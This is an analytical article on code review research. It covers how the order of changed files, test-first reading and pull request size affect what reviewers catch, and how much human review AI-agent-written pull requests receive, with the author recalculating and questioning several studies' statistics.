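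The IntelliJ IDEA study started with 51,566 reviews from January 2020 to February 2023. It excluded reviews with only one changed file or no comments on the changed files, and ignored edits made after the first comment, which left 9,475. The average code change had 15 files and 572 added lines, but reviewers commented on fewer than two of the files.

Files further down the list received fewer comments, as in Fregnan and colleagues' open-source data. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.121 compared with −0.203, though the two studies calculated it differently.

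### Scoring an order against old comments

Bagirov and colleagues compared three file orders: alphabetical by path, random, and by diff size, starting with the files that had the most added and removed lines. They scored each order by how close to the top it put the files that reviewers had commented on.

Suppose the reviewer of the shop's pull request commented on Invoice.java and Quote.java, which are second and fourth alphabetically. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first commented file, so alphabetical order scores 1/2. If Quote.java has the most edited lines, sorting by size puts it first and scores 1. Random order scores 0.64 on average. An ordering's mean reciprocal rank is its average score over all reviews.

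A second measure, nDCG, counts every commented file but gives less weight to those lower in the list. Each commented file at position i adds 1/log(i+1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest possible total. In the example, alphabetical order scores 0.65, and sorting by size scores 0.92 if Invoice.java has the third-largest diff.

| Order | Mean reciprocal rank | nDCG | Share of the first ten files with comments |
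|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.491 | 0.607 | 27.8% |
| Alphabetical | 0.538 | 0.646 | 28.5% |
| Largest diff first | 0.560 | 0.657 | 28.3% |

Sorting by size beat alphabetical order on the first two measures by statistically significant but tiny margins. Reciprocal ranks of 0.538 and 0.560 correspond to positions of 1.86 and 1.79. The third measure could hardly have differed, because any order gives the same result for a change with ten files or fewer.

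The advantage was larger for Kotlin files, where sorting by size raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.448 to 0.538. For Java files it rose only from 0.534 to 0.544. Sorting by size scored about the same in both languages, so the advantage differed mainly because alphabetical order placed the commented Kotlin files lower than the commented Java files. The Kotlin files may tend to be in folders further down the list.

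### What old comments can't show

All the comments in this study came from reviews in which the tool listed the files alphabetically. The researchers worked out afterwards where each new order would have put the commented files, so the study can't show whether sorting by size would change what reviewers find.

The old comments also favour alphabetical order, since some files received comments partly because they were at the top. Bagirov and colleagues point this out and suspect that they underestimated the benefit of sorting by size. But they don't discuss a bias in the other direction. A file with 200 edited lines has many more places to comment than a file with five. Even if reviewers commented on lines at random, the largest files would collect the most comments, and sorting by size would score well.

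Comments also leave out the problems reviewers missed, which a better order should help them find. The researchers looked at 235 reviews containing files that reviewers had passed over at first and commented on only in a later round. For these files, the mean reciprocal rank was practically the same in alphabetical order (0.364) and by size (0.370). The sample is small, but it comes closest to testing whether a better order has that benefit.

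### Showing reviewers the important files first

Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction*, did show reviewers a new file order. They worked with 29 experienced developers at a company where more than 800 people contribute to the same project. The code changes were recent and had five files each, and none of the developers had written or reviewed them.

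The researchers knew from the original reviews which files had received comments or needed revision, so they could put these "hot-spots" first. They asked each developer to review one change in this order and another in alphabetical order, and asked a second developer to review the same two changes with the orders swapped. Not everyone finished both, which left 55 reviews.

| Outcome | Alphabetical (28 reviews) | Hot-spots first (27 reviews) |
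|---|---|---|
| Comments | 65 | 77 |
| Comments that identified a known hot-spot | 27 | 40 |
| Hot-spot files commented on | 18 of 88 (20%) | 23 of 80 (29%) |
| Median review time | 11.4 minutes | 11.4 minutes |

Every difference favors the new order, which took no extra time, but the counts are small. If order made no difference, a gap like the one in hot-spot files would occur more than one time in five, and a gap like 40 comments against 27 about one time in ten. Both estimates treat files and comments as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

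This was also the most favourable test possible, because no tool can predict exactly which files a reviewer will comment on. Even so, participants left no comments on about 70 per cent of the hot-spot files.

The new order caused confusion in three of the 27 reviews, where a participant wrote that a C++ header file was missing, then found it further down the list and withdrew the comment. A header declares what the matching code file contains, and programmers expect to see the two together, which is consistent with Baum and colleagues' principles for grouping related parts.

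### How well a tool can predict the hot-spots

Olewicki and colleagues then trained models to predict hot-spots in five other projects, three of them open source. The models used the words in the edited code, the size of the edits, and the history of the file, its author and its reviewers. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged files that are hot-spots with the share of hot-spots that are flagged, were between 40 and 62 per cent. For example, a model scores 50 per cent if half of the files it flags are hot-spots and it flags half of the hot-spots.

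Among the features describing the edits and their history, those based on size were the most useful in all five projects. These models may therefore work largely like the simple rule tested at JetBrains. A model trained on reviews in which files were listed alphabetically may also learn the position effect, and predict that a file needs attention because files near the top have usually received it.

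When the researchers replayed old reviews, sorting files by the predictions put 9 to 50 per cent more hot-spots in the first half or quarter of the list than alphabetical order did. But nobody reviewed code in the predicted order. Bouraffa and colleagues attribute the 23 per cent rise in comments per review to this prediction method, but the rise came from the experiment in which the researchers already knew where the hot-spots were.

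### Tests before production code

A tool can recognise test files without any prediction. Alphabetical order usually puts them last, but some developers recommend reading them first to learn what the code is supposed to do.

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, ran an experiment with 92 participants, mostly professional developers. They planted bugs and maintainability problems in the production code and tests of two changes to JPacman, the game that di Biase and colleagues also used. They randomly assigned each participant to see the tests first, the production code first or only the production code. Participants who had both could switch between them with a button.

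| What participants saw | Bugs found in production code | Maintainability problems found in production code | Bugs found in tests | Maintainability problems found in tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% | 18% | 7 min 11 s |
| Production code first | 33% | 21% | 17% | 13% | 6 min 27 s |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | – | – | 5 min 29 s |

Participants who saw the tests first found more than twice the share of bugs in the tests, but well under half the share of maintainability problems in the production code. Only these two differences were significant (p < 0.01).

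Spadini and colleagues conclude that reading tests first does not change the share of bugs that reviewers find in production code. Reviewers who read tests first found 28 per cent, against 33 per cent in the comparison group, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real loss of five percentage points. It had 154 reviews, or about 50 per group, although the published group sizes add up to 182.

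As with the 64 per cent figure in the file-position study, the odds ratio for test bugs has been confused with a ratio of probabilities. The paper describes an odds ratio of 3.49 as almost 250 per cent "more chances" of finding a test bug. In a talk for Never Work in Theory, Bacchelli said the group that saw the tests first was 250 per cent more likely to find it. The detection rates were 40 and 17 per cent, so that group was 2.35 times as likely to find the bug, or 135 per cent more likely.

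Even the published odds ratio of 3.49 for test bugs seems to be a slip. The regression coefficient is 1.179, which gives an odds ratio of e^1.179, or 3.25, and the percentages in the table give the same figure. 3.49 is e^1.25, and 1.25 is the size of the coefficient for maintainability problems in production code.

Putting tests first therefore mostly moved attention from one kind of code to another, as one would expect if reviewers' attention is limited. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) summarizes the experiment as finding no significant effect on the overall quality and quantity of comments. That summary leaves out the trade-off, which is what a team would most want to know about. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a team relies on its tests. A faulty test can let production bugs through for years, but a confusing production file also slows down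 everyone who edits it.

In a separate survey of 103 developers, only 18 said that they always or almost always start with the tests. Many considered production code more important, and some didn't trust their colleagues' tests enough to learn from them. Six said they turned to the tests when the production code was unfamiliar. If that is a good strategy, a rule that puts tests first for everyone would help some reviewers and hinder others.

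### The order in which reviewers comment

Reviewers don't have to follow the listed file order, and their comments give some indication of the order they use. Bouraffa and colleagues studied 23,241 pull requests from 100 popular Java and Python projects, using only the first round of review and one reviewer for each. They called a review non-alphabetical if the reviewer commented on a file listed before one they had already commented on. By this definition, 10,377 reviews (44.6 per cent) were non-alphabetical.

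They then checked whether these reviews followed another rule:

- In 20.6 per cent, reviewers commented on the files from the largest diff to the smallest.
- In 17.6 per cent, they began with the files most similar to the pull request's title and description, as measured by a language model.
- Where the pull request included both tests and production code, they commented on all the tests first in 29 per cent.

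These shares mean little without knowing how often a reviewer would match a rule by chance, which the researchers did not calculate. Two files have only two possible orders, so a random order matches any given rule half the time. Three files have six possible orders, and four have 24. The table compares the published counts with these chances, assuming that a reviewer choosing files at random finishes each one before moving on.

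| Files with comments | Non-alphabetical reviews | Expected if random | Of these, largest diff first | Of these, most similar first | Expected if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 50% | 38% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 52% | 83% | 11% | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 60% | 96% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Reviewers departed from alphabetical order much less often than chance would predict, so the order of the list does influence the order in which they review files. The share of non-alphabetical reviews rose with the number of files, but more files also allow more non-alphabetical orders. When reviewers commented on ten files out of alphabetical order, they still started with the alphabetically first of those ten about half the time.

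The alternative rules match no more reviews than chance would. Across all non-alphabetical reviews, random order would match "largest diff first" about 27 per cent of the time, more than the 20.6 per cent observed. The 20.6 per cent is therefore not evidence that a fifth of these reviewers chose to start with the largest diff. The shortfall doesn't show that reviewers avoid large diffs either, because some went back to a file they had already commented on, which rules out an exact match with any order.

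The 29 per cent for tests has a different problem. If a reviewer comments on one production file and one test, and the test is lower in the list, the only way to depart from alphabetical order is to comment on the test first. A review that departs from the order in this way counts as "test first" whatever the reviewer had in mind. In reviews with comments on three or more files, reviewers tended to comment on production code first.

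Bouraffa and colleagues also found that non-alphabetical reviewers commented on a larger share of the files (42.1 per cent against 39.0), and suggest that tools should encourage such reviews. But the causation may be reversed. Someone who comments on six files has many more chances to move back up the list than someone who comments on two, so thorough reviews will more often count as non-alphabetical even if order has no effect on thoroughness.

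The order of comments may also differ from the order of reading, because a reviewer can read the whole change before commenting. Bouraffa and colleagues acknowledge this but think few reviewers would make the extra effort to read through a demanding change first.

Olewicki and colleagues have more direct evidence, because their review page recorded when participants opened each file. With five files in alphabetical order, participants opened the top file 2.25th on average and the bottom one 3.42nd. These averages would have been 1 and 5 if everyone had followed the list, and both about 3 if the list had no influence. They were almost the same with hot-spots first (2.26 and 3.30), so the files' positions influenced the opening order, not their contents. Some participants started from the bottom, so moving a file to the top doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will read it first.

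### What developers ask for

In Rahman and colleagues' 2026 survey of 1,355 developers, 53.9 per cent called alphabetical order suboptimal, 10.2 per cent called it optimal and 35.9 per cent were neutral. The researchers counted 1,069 developers' answers to this question. Those who follow alphabetical order rated it about as poorly as those who don't.

However, few people would call any tool's default setting "optimal". When respondents explained their ratings, the most common theme was favourable. In 293 responses, they said alphabetical order was predictable and familiar, often because their own development environment lists files the same way. In another 203, they said it was good enough for small or routine reviews. The most common complaint, in 214 responses, was that it didn't match how they wanted to approach the change, for instance by starting with the core logic.

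The researchers also asked how respondents would like tools to present the files.

| Request | Responses |
|---|---|
| Follow the dependencies between files | 489 |
| Group files by module, feature or type | 452 |
| Link related files to each other | 427 |
| Put the most critical changes first | 405 |
| Sort by the size of the edits | 20 |
| Let the author choose the order | 19 |
| Follow the order in which the author made the edits | 8 |
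| Let an AI or other tool choose the order | 3 |

The steep drop from 405 to 20 may partly reflect which options the questionnaire offered. Still, hardly anyone asked for the order that JetBrains' researchers tested. The most popular request resembles the orders that Baum and colleagues tested, but their study had too few participants to reach a clear result. About 63 per cent wanted to customise the order, and 8 per cent were against it. Customisation would satisfy people who disagree about the best order, but a reviewer needs to know something about the change before choosing one.

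Some of the survey's headline figures make respondents seem more worried than their answers show. According to the abstract, 63.9 per cent were concerned that the default order might make them miss bugs, but that figure combines "yes" and "maybe" answers, and only about 8 per cent said yes. The abstract also gives 57.6 per cent as the share who reported more context switching and fatigue because of alphabetical order. In the results, that figure is the share who use some other strategy to get through the files.

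The sample probably over-represents developers with strong opinions about file order, because those who had never thought about it had little reason to answer. Rahman and colleagues emailed 6,157 contributors to 182 open-source projects and encouraged them to pass the survey on. They received 1,392 responses, so at least three-quarters of the people they emailed didn't answer.

A larger or more representative survey would give a better estimate of how many developers want a different file order. It couldn't show whether a different order would help them find more defects, because respondents can't report bugs they never noticed.

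## The 2026 study of 330,343 pull requests: position, size and later bug fixes

Project histories record some of the bugs that reviewers missed, because developers fix them later. In *Does Order Matter?*, published in September 2026, Rahman and colleagues used these fixes to test whether reviewers miss more defects in files further down the list. They found that the next change to a file late in the list was slightly more likely to be a bug fix. But the difference is so small, and the measure so rough, that it may have nothing to do with reviewers' attention.

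The researchers began with 939,011 merged pull requests from 182 projects, 133 from the Apache Software Foundation and 49 other popular projects on GitHub. The dataset covered Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. After excluding pull requests with no reviewer or only one file, they had 330,343. They analysed 756,814 file instances. Each instance is one file in one pull request, so the same file can count many times.

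### How a later fix becomes a "latent bug"

For each file, the researchers listed, in order, the pull requests that had changed it. In their example, sampleFile.java appears in pull requests 5, 10, 33, 41 and 57. If only number 33 fixed a bug, the labels are as follows.

| Pull request | Next change to the file | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10, not a fix | Clean |
| 10 | 33, a bug fix | Latent bug |
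| 33 | 41, not a fix | Clean |
| 41 | 57, not a fix | Clean |
| 57 | None | Not counted |

If a file's next change after pull request 10 is a fix, the researchers assume that the reviewer of number 10 probably missed something, so they use the file's position in that pull request. But the defect may date from pull request 5. They would then count the miss against the reviewer of number 10, who may not have had the faulty lines in the diff, rather than the reviewer of number 5, who did.

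By this measure, 57.5 per cent of the file instances had a latent bug, but that figure excludes files that no later pull request changed. The study's breakdown by size implies that the 330,343 pull requests contained at least 1.7 million file instances, so the figure covers fewer than 45 per cent of them. If none of the excluded instances had a latent bug, the overall rate would be at most 26 per cent.

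This exclusion could also distort comparisons between positions. Suppose that of 100 files at the top of the list, 80 change again, 40 of them in a bug fix. Of 100 files at the bottom, 20 change again, 15 of them in a bug fix. The latent-bug rate is then 50 per cent at the top and 75 per cent at the bottom, even though more of the top files had bug fixes.

### What counts as a bug fix

Rahman and colleagues identified fixes by searching commit messages for "bug", "fix", "fixup", "error", "crash" and "fail". A commit is a saved set of edits, and a pull request may contain several. They left out messages that also mentioned refactoring or documentation. Two experienced developers checked 384 messages and agreed with 97 and 99 per cent of the labels. Their agreement supports the labelling, but the check didn't test whether an earlier reviewer had missed the defects being fixed.

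Other checks of keyword searches have given very different results. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) reports accuracies of 94 to 97.6 per cent in three samples. In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), professional developers judged 400 commits and decided that 36 per cent of the supposed fixes were not fixes. One message had matched because it mentioned "infix operators". In *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), König, Goldenits and colleagues found that keywords recovered fewer than half of the manually validated fixes. These results partly measure different things, since a keyword can usually be right when it appears and still be absent from most fixes.

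The errors also vary between projects. In the programming-languages study, false positives ranged from 10 per cent in one project to 80 per cent in another, mostly because of how developers worded their messages. A project that uses "fix" in most of its messages and merges large pull requests will raise the latent-bug rate at late positions, even if its reviewers read carefully.

A repair made within a single pull request can also be counted as a fix for an earlier change. Suppose the online shop's developer next adds gift vouchers, breaks a test, and commits the repair to Invoice.java with the message "fix failing test". Because of that commit, the whole pull request counts as a bug fix. Invoice.java is then counted as having had a latent bug in the earlier discount change, though nothing was wrong with it there.

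This could explain much of the 57.5 per cent. In the programming-languages study, a longer keyword list flagged about 37 per cent of all commits. If two commits in a pull request change the same file and each has a 37 per cent chance of a match, the chance that at least one matches is 60 per cent.

Real bug fixes can also make the counts less accurate, because developers often tidy up other code in the same commit. *The Repeat Offenders* (2025), a study of bug-prone methods, addresses this in its strictest dataset by counting only commits that changed a single method. Rahman and colleagues counted every file that a bug-fixing commit touched.

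### A rise of 4.8 points over 30 positions

The latent-bug rate was 56.7 per cent for files in the first position and 61.5 per cent for those in the thirtieth. The average position was 8.95 for files with a latent bug and 8.58 for clean files. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was 0.044, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. If you picked one file of each kind at random, the one with the latent bug would be further down its list about 51 per cent of the time.

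If the rate rises steadily, it is about 0.7 points higher for a file in fifth place than for one in first place. In the 2022 experiment, detection dropped by 17 points between the same two places. The mining study doesn't confirm an effect of that size, though the two figures measure different things and many reviewers don't follow the listed order.

The association between file position and later bug fixes may not show an effect of position, because late positions exist only in large pull requests. A file in first place can come from a pull request of any size, but a file in thirtieth place must come from one with at least 30 files. If a project had equal numbers of 10-file and 30-file pull requests, with latent-bug rates of 50 and 60 per cent at every position, the combined rate would be 55 per cent for positions 1 to 10 and 60 per cent for positions 11 to 30, even though position had no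 effect.

| Position | Pull requests that have it | Latent-bug rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Both sizes | 55% |
| 11 to 30 | Only those with 30 files | 60% |

The rate rises by five points down the list, although position makes no difference within any pull request. In the real data, pull requests with two or three files also had high rates, which raises the rates for the earliest positions. Mixing pull requests of different sizes could therefore hide part of a real position effect as easily as create a false one.

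Rahman and colleagues do not report a model that predicts latent bugs from position and size together, which would be needed to separate the two. They say they reduced the problem by modelling size jointly with bug status, but that model predicts comments rather than latent bugs.

File type is another possible cause. Test files tend to come late in alphabetical order, and developers who fix a bug often add a test for it. The test file then appears in a bug-fixing commit even if it never contained a defect. The researchers repeated their analysis on source code alone, which they selected by file extension, and got similar results. But DiscountTest.java has the same extension as Discount.java, so filtering by extension doesn't exclude test files.

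The researchers acknowledge that they did not adjust for each file's complexity or how often it changed. They suspect that early files are more often shared code that many other files depend on, and are therefore more prone to defects. That would weaken the pattern they found, while the tests would strengthen it.

The p-values, all below 0.001, don't help distinguish between these explanations. With 756,814 file instances, almost any difference is statistically significant, whatever its cause. The tests also treat files as independent, although one bug-fixing commit can label several files from the same pull request.

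### The dip at ten files

Size had a weak association with latent bugs, but a stronger one than position did. The latent bug rate was above 60 per cent in pull requests with two or three files, 35.1 per cent in those with ten, and above 59 per cent in those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that medium-sized changes work best because reviewers of very small changes lack context and reviewers of very large ones have too much to take in.

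The study describes the dip as covering pull requests of around ten files, but its chi-square result makes a wide dip unlikely. The chi-square statistic adds up how far each size's rate is from the average, giving more weight to sizes with more files. At a rate of 35.1 per cent, every 1,000 files add about 205 to the total. The reported total for all sizes is 6,822, so at most about 33,000 files, or 4.4 per cent, can have come from sizes with a rate that low.

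A single pull request size would supply roughly that many. Pull requests with six to nine files contained at least 90,000 file instances per size on average, and the study counted fewer than half of all instances. Pull requests with nine and eleven files may have had somewhat lower rates than average, but their rates can hardly have dropped by the full amount.

A dip this narrow is hard to explain by context or mental effort, since reviewing ten files can't be very different from reviewing nine or eleven. A quirk in the data seems more likely. For example, a project might have a release script that updates the same ten files every time. Each update would be followed by another routine update, so the study would label all ten files clean. This is only a guess, but repeating the analysis with each project left out in turn would show whether a single project produces the dip.

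The smallest pull requests may also have a high rate because many of them are bug fixes, often to files that keep needing repairs, which is a simpler explanation than missing context. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) studied Google Chrome and Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and found that earlier defects were among the strongest predictors of later ones, along with the amount of code and who had written it. Without adjusting for a file's history, researchers can't tell whether small pull requests get worse reviews or just change files that are more prone to defects.

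Rahman and colleagues advise against aiming for ten files. They recommend keeping changes small enough to manage but large enough to make sense. This advice is reasonable and doesn't depend on the dip.

### Fewer comments per file

The researchers also fitted a hurdle model to the comments, as in the 2022 study. Each additional file in the pull request lowered a given file's odds of getting a comment by 8.7 per cent, which compounds to 81 per cent from 2 files to 20. Among files that did get comments, the expected number of comments fell by 1.7 per cent per additional file, or 27 per cent from 2 files to 20.

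Rahman and colleagues interpret this as attention spread too thinly. But the odds would also fall if reviewers wrote the same number of comments and divided them among more files. If a reviewer always comments on exactly one file, each file's chance of a comment is 1 in 2 in a two-file change and 1 in 20 in a twenty-file change, so the odds fall from 1 to 1/19, or by 95 per cent. For any fixed average number of commented files, they fall by at least 90 per cent.

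The 81 per cent fall in the model is smaller than that, which means reviewers commented on more files in the larger change. The table shows this for a file with a 20 per cent chance of a comment in a two-file pull request.

| Files in the pull request | Chance of a comment on a given file | Average number of files with comments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4.6% | 0.9 |

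The slight decline after ten files may come from the model's assumption that every extra file lowers the odds by the same percentage. In other data, total comments rise with change size. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, studied 2 million pull requests at 102 companies in *Do Larger Pull Requests Receive More Extensive Reviews?* and found that the average number of comments rose with the number of files changed. *Modern Code Review*, which draws on logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google, reports that comments per change rose with the number of lines to a peak of 12.5 at about 1,250 lines.

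So reviewers still comment on large changes, but their comments don't increase in proportion to the number of files. If every file needed equal scrutiny and got it, each file's chance of receiving a comment would stay at 20 per cent. Some of the shortfall is probably due to lost attention, and some may arise because large changes include many files that need little discussion, such as twenty files in which the author renamed the same method. Fregnan and colleagues' model adjusted for edited lines, test files and the number of commenters, but the 2026 study's model included only size and whether the file later needed a fix.

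### More comments on files that later needed a fix

Files with a latent bug received slightly more comments than clean files. After adjusting for size, their odds of having any comment were 17 per cent higher, and among files with comments, the buggy ones had 6 per cent more. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap", meaning that visible review activity doesn't necessarily prevent defects.

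This is a sound warning against treating comments as proof of a thorough review. It doesn't show that comments fail to prevent defects, because reviewers may comment most on the files most likely to contain them. In the following invented example, a comment lowers the chance of a later fix by ten percentage points for every kind of file.

| Files | Later fixed, with comments | Later fixed, without comments |
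|---|---|---|
| 100 complex files | 35 of 50 (70%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| 100 simple files | 4 of 10 (40%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| All 200 | 39 of 60 (65%) | 85 of 140 (61%) |

Overall, the files with comments need more fixes, even though the comments helped. The odds ratio in the last row is 1.20, close to the 1.17 in the study. A later fix can even result from a good review, as when a reviewer points out a problem and the author agrees to fix it in the next pull request.

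In their discussion, Rahman and colleagues also write that files in positions that attract more comments are disproportionately associated with latent bugs. Their figures suggest the opposite, since files at the top of the list get the most comments but the first position's rate of 56.7 per cent is slightly below the average.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) provides better evidence. It compares reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Every change contained a known defect, so the researchers didn't have to infer one from a later commit message. Reviewers were more likely to miss the defect when the file had more comments or the change involved more directories, and more likely to catch it when the review took longer. Code complexity doesn't readily explain the result for comments, because the same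 statistical model included complexity, and reviewers were more likely to catch the defect in more complex files.

Krutauz and colleagues found that review measures in general add little to predictions of later defects. In Qt and Chrome, models without those measures fitted the data at least as well as models with them. Changes that nobody had discussed tended to be in files with many earlier defects, so a file's history can also make a lack of comments look harmful.

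### Do small effects add up?

Rahman and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They describe their results as associations, not proof that alphabetical order causes bugs, and the latent-bug label as a practical proxy rather than ground truth for any one defect. They also argue that even a slight disadvantage for late files can matter, because the default order applies to every pull request with several files and the effect would add up across thousands of reviews.

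In the study's data, if position caused the whole difference and every file had the rate of files in first place, the overall rate would fall from 57.5 to 56.7 per cent. The number of latent bugs would fall by about 6,000 out of 435,087, or 1.4 per cent. No order could achieve this, because only one file in each pull request can be first.

The large number of reviews also doesn't make the explanation more certain, because a bias from test files or the wording of commit messages would not average out across thousands of reviews any more than a real effect would. The data are public, so others could compare early and late files within the same pull request. Because those files share a project and a change size, the comparison would rule out two of the main alternative explanations, but it would still have to account for tests and each file's history.

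## Human review of AI-written pull requests

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from changes that people wrote, but AI coding agents now write many pull requests. A developer describes a task, and the agent edits the files, runs the tests and proposes the result. Whether these pull requests are larger than human ones depends on the agent. When they are larger, the findings on size suggest that reviewers will miss more defects in them.

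### Some agents submit larger changes, others smaller

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-authored pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones, all from popular Python projects in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents wrote on GitHub. The table converts the paper's effect sizes into the chance that a randomly chosen agent pull request is larger than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. A chance of 50 per cent would mean no difference.

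| Agent | Larger in lines | Larger in files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64% | 63% |
| Devin | 63% | 52% |
| Cursor | 48% | 44% |
| OpenAI Codex | 45% | 48% |
| GitHub Copilot | 41% | 41% |
| All five together | 49% | 47% |

Claude Code's pull requests tended to have more lines and files than human ones, and Copilot's tended to have fewer of both. Devin's had more lines but about the same number of files. Together, the five agents' pull requests did not differ detectably from human ones in lines, but this result depends on the mix of agents, because Codex wrote three-quarters of the merged agent-authored pull requests the researchers collected.

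The differences may come from the tasks as much as from the agents, since developers may give Claude Code bigger jobs. The comparison also leaves out rejected pull requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites studies in which projects merged large agent-authored changes less often than small ones, so the pull requests reviewers receive may be larger than these figures suggest. The data end in November 2025 and describe an earlier generation of agents.

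Most agent-authored pull requests are within SmartBear's maximum of 400 lines, but a substantial minority are not. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 of them from AIDev. Their figures put the median between 68 and 104 changed lines. In the 20% of the data for which they give more detail, a quarter had more than 324 lines.

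Company data show a clearer increase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. After the company began pushing for more use of AI, the median pull request had 66 lines if the company labelled it as AI-written and 41 if it did not. The number of files per pull request stayed the same.

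*We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a blog post about two projects at the software company Lunar Logic, reports a larger increase. The median pull request was 66 lines in a project where developers wrote most of the code and 210 in one where Claude wrote all of it. The share of pull requests above 500 lines was 13 per cent in the first project and 33 per cent in the second. Nobody counted bugs, and the author inferred the subtitle's claim, "Now We Catch Fewer Bugs", from SmartBear's chart of defect density, which can't show what share of the defects reviewers catch.

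### Who reviews them

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted who had commented on 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in AIDev.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those with a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% | – |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |
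| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |

The shares in this table are calculated from the counts. The paper's text gives 40.34 per cent for reviews by people and agents together, which would make the last column add up to 109 per cent.

People took part in the recorded review of only 5,350 of these pull requests, or 16 per cent. The low share seems to have more to do with the projects than with AI. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agent-authored and human-authored pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the former and 30.8 per cent of the latter. In the remaining projects, they took part in reviewing about 10 per cent of the agent-authored ones. In the projects that allowed a comparison, people reviewed without an AI in 8 per cent of the reviewed agent-authored pull requests and 25 per cent of the reviewed human-authored ones.

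Someone may have read a pull request that has no recorded review. Duma and colleagues counted only comments, so their data miss reviewers who read every line and approved without commenting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests were approved this way. The developer who gave the agent its task may also have read the code before opening the pull request. Farrag notes that many agent-authored pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project. The counts can also overstate human review, because "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counted as review whether or not the person had read the code.

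In Dao and colleagues' data, developers merged 28 per cent of agent-authored pull requests in under a minute. The median one had 68 changed lines, which take about ten minutes to read at 400 lines an hour. Either someone had read the code before the pull request existed, or nobody read it properly before merging it. The share merged in under a minute was 43 per cent for Codex and 0.1 per cent for Copilot. This gap probably reflects when each tool opens the pull request more than how careful its users are.

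### More comments, but fewer from people

Studies disagree about whether agent-authored pull requests attract more comments. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found an average of 2.24 comments per agent-authored pull request and 1.54 per human one, although the median was 1 for both. Devin's pull requests had more comments than human ones, and Codex's had fewer. Farrag reports that Khelifi and colleagues found that people intervened in a smaller share of agent-authored pull requests than of human ones.

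Much of the disagreement disappears when comments by people and by AI reviewers are counted separately. The next table shows Duma and colleagues' comment counts divided by the number of pull requests in the projects that had both kinds.

| Comments per pull request | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| From anyone | 2.40 | 1.79 |
| From people | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| From people, without commands to agents and other tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

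Agent-authored pull requests had more comments in total but fewer from people. The last row probably exaggerates the gap, because a reviewer's request to correct a mistake counts as a review comment when the author is human but may count as a command when the author is an agent.

He and colleagues excluded comments by bots and still found about 9 per cent more comments on AI-labelled pull requests. They compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, which Duma and colleagues did not. They also studied a single company, where every pull request had a colleague behind it who could reply. Findings on the number of review rounds conflict too. He and colleagues found no difference, while Zhong and colleagues found 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code, according to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*

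Size is the best single predictor of how much review activity an agent-authored pull request will generate. Dao and colleagues measured effort as the number of reviews and comments, including those by bots, and tried to identify the top fifth. In a pair with one pull request from the top fifth and one from the rest, the larger was the high-effort one 93 per cent of the time. In projects outside the model's training data, this fell to 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Adding other features, such as file types, raised the figure for these projects to 83 per cent. Projects evidently differ in how much review activity a change of a given size receives.

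This measure of effort has the usual weakness of comment counts, and it also includes AI reviewers' remarks that nobody reads.

### When output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the AI label. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

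| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew, to 3.1 times its earlier size. The share without a human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of such pull requests rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

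Suppose a reviewer at this company used to receive ten pull requests a week, each of the median length, 35 lines. At 400 lines an hour, near the top of SmartBear's recommended range, reading them took 53 minutes. The same reviewer now receives twenty pull requests of 61 lines each, which take just over three hours. Limiting the size of each pull request would not help this reviewer, because none of them is large and the problem is the total number of lines.

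At 400 lines an hour, a 2,000-line pull request takes five hours to review, or four sessions of at most 90 minutes each. A reviewer with only one hour can read the first 400 lines and leave 1,600 unread, or go through everything at 2,000 lines an hour. The five hours are a rough guide, since participants in Baum and colleagues' study could skim moved code without missing much. Splitting the change wouldn't shorten the reading, but it would give the reviewer natural places to stop.

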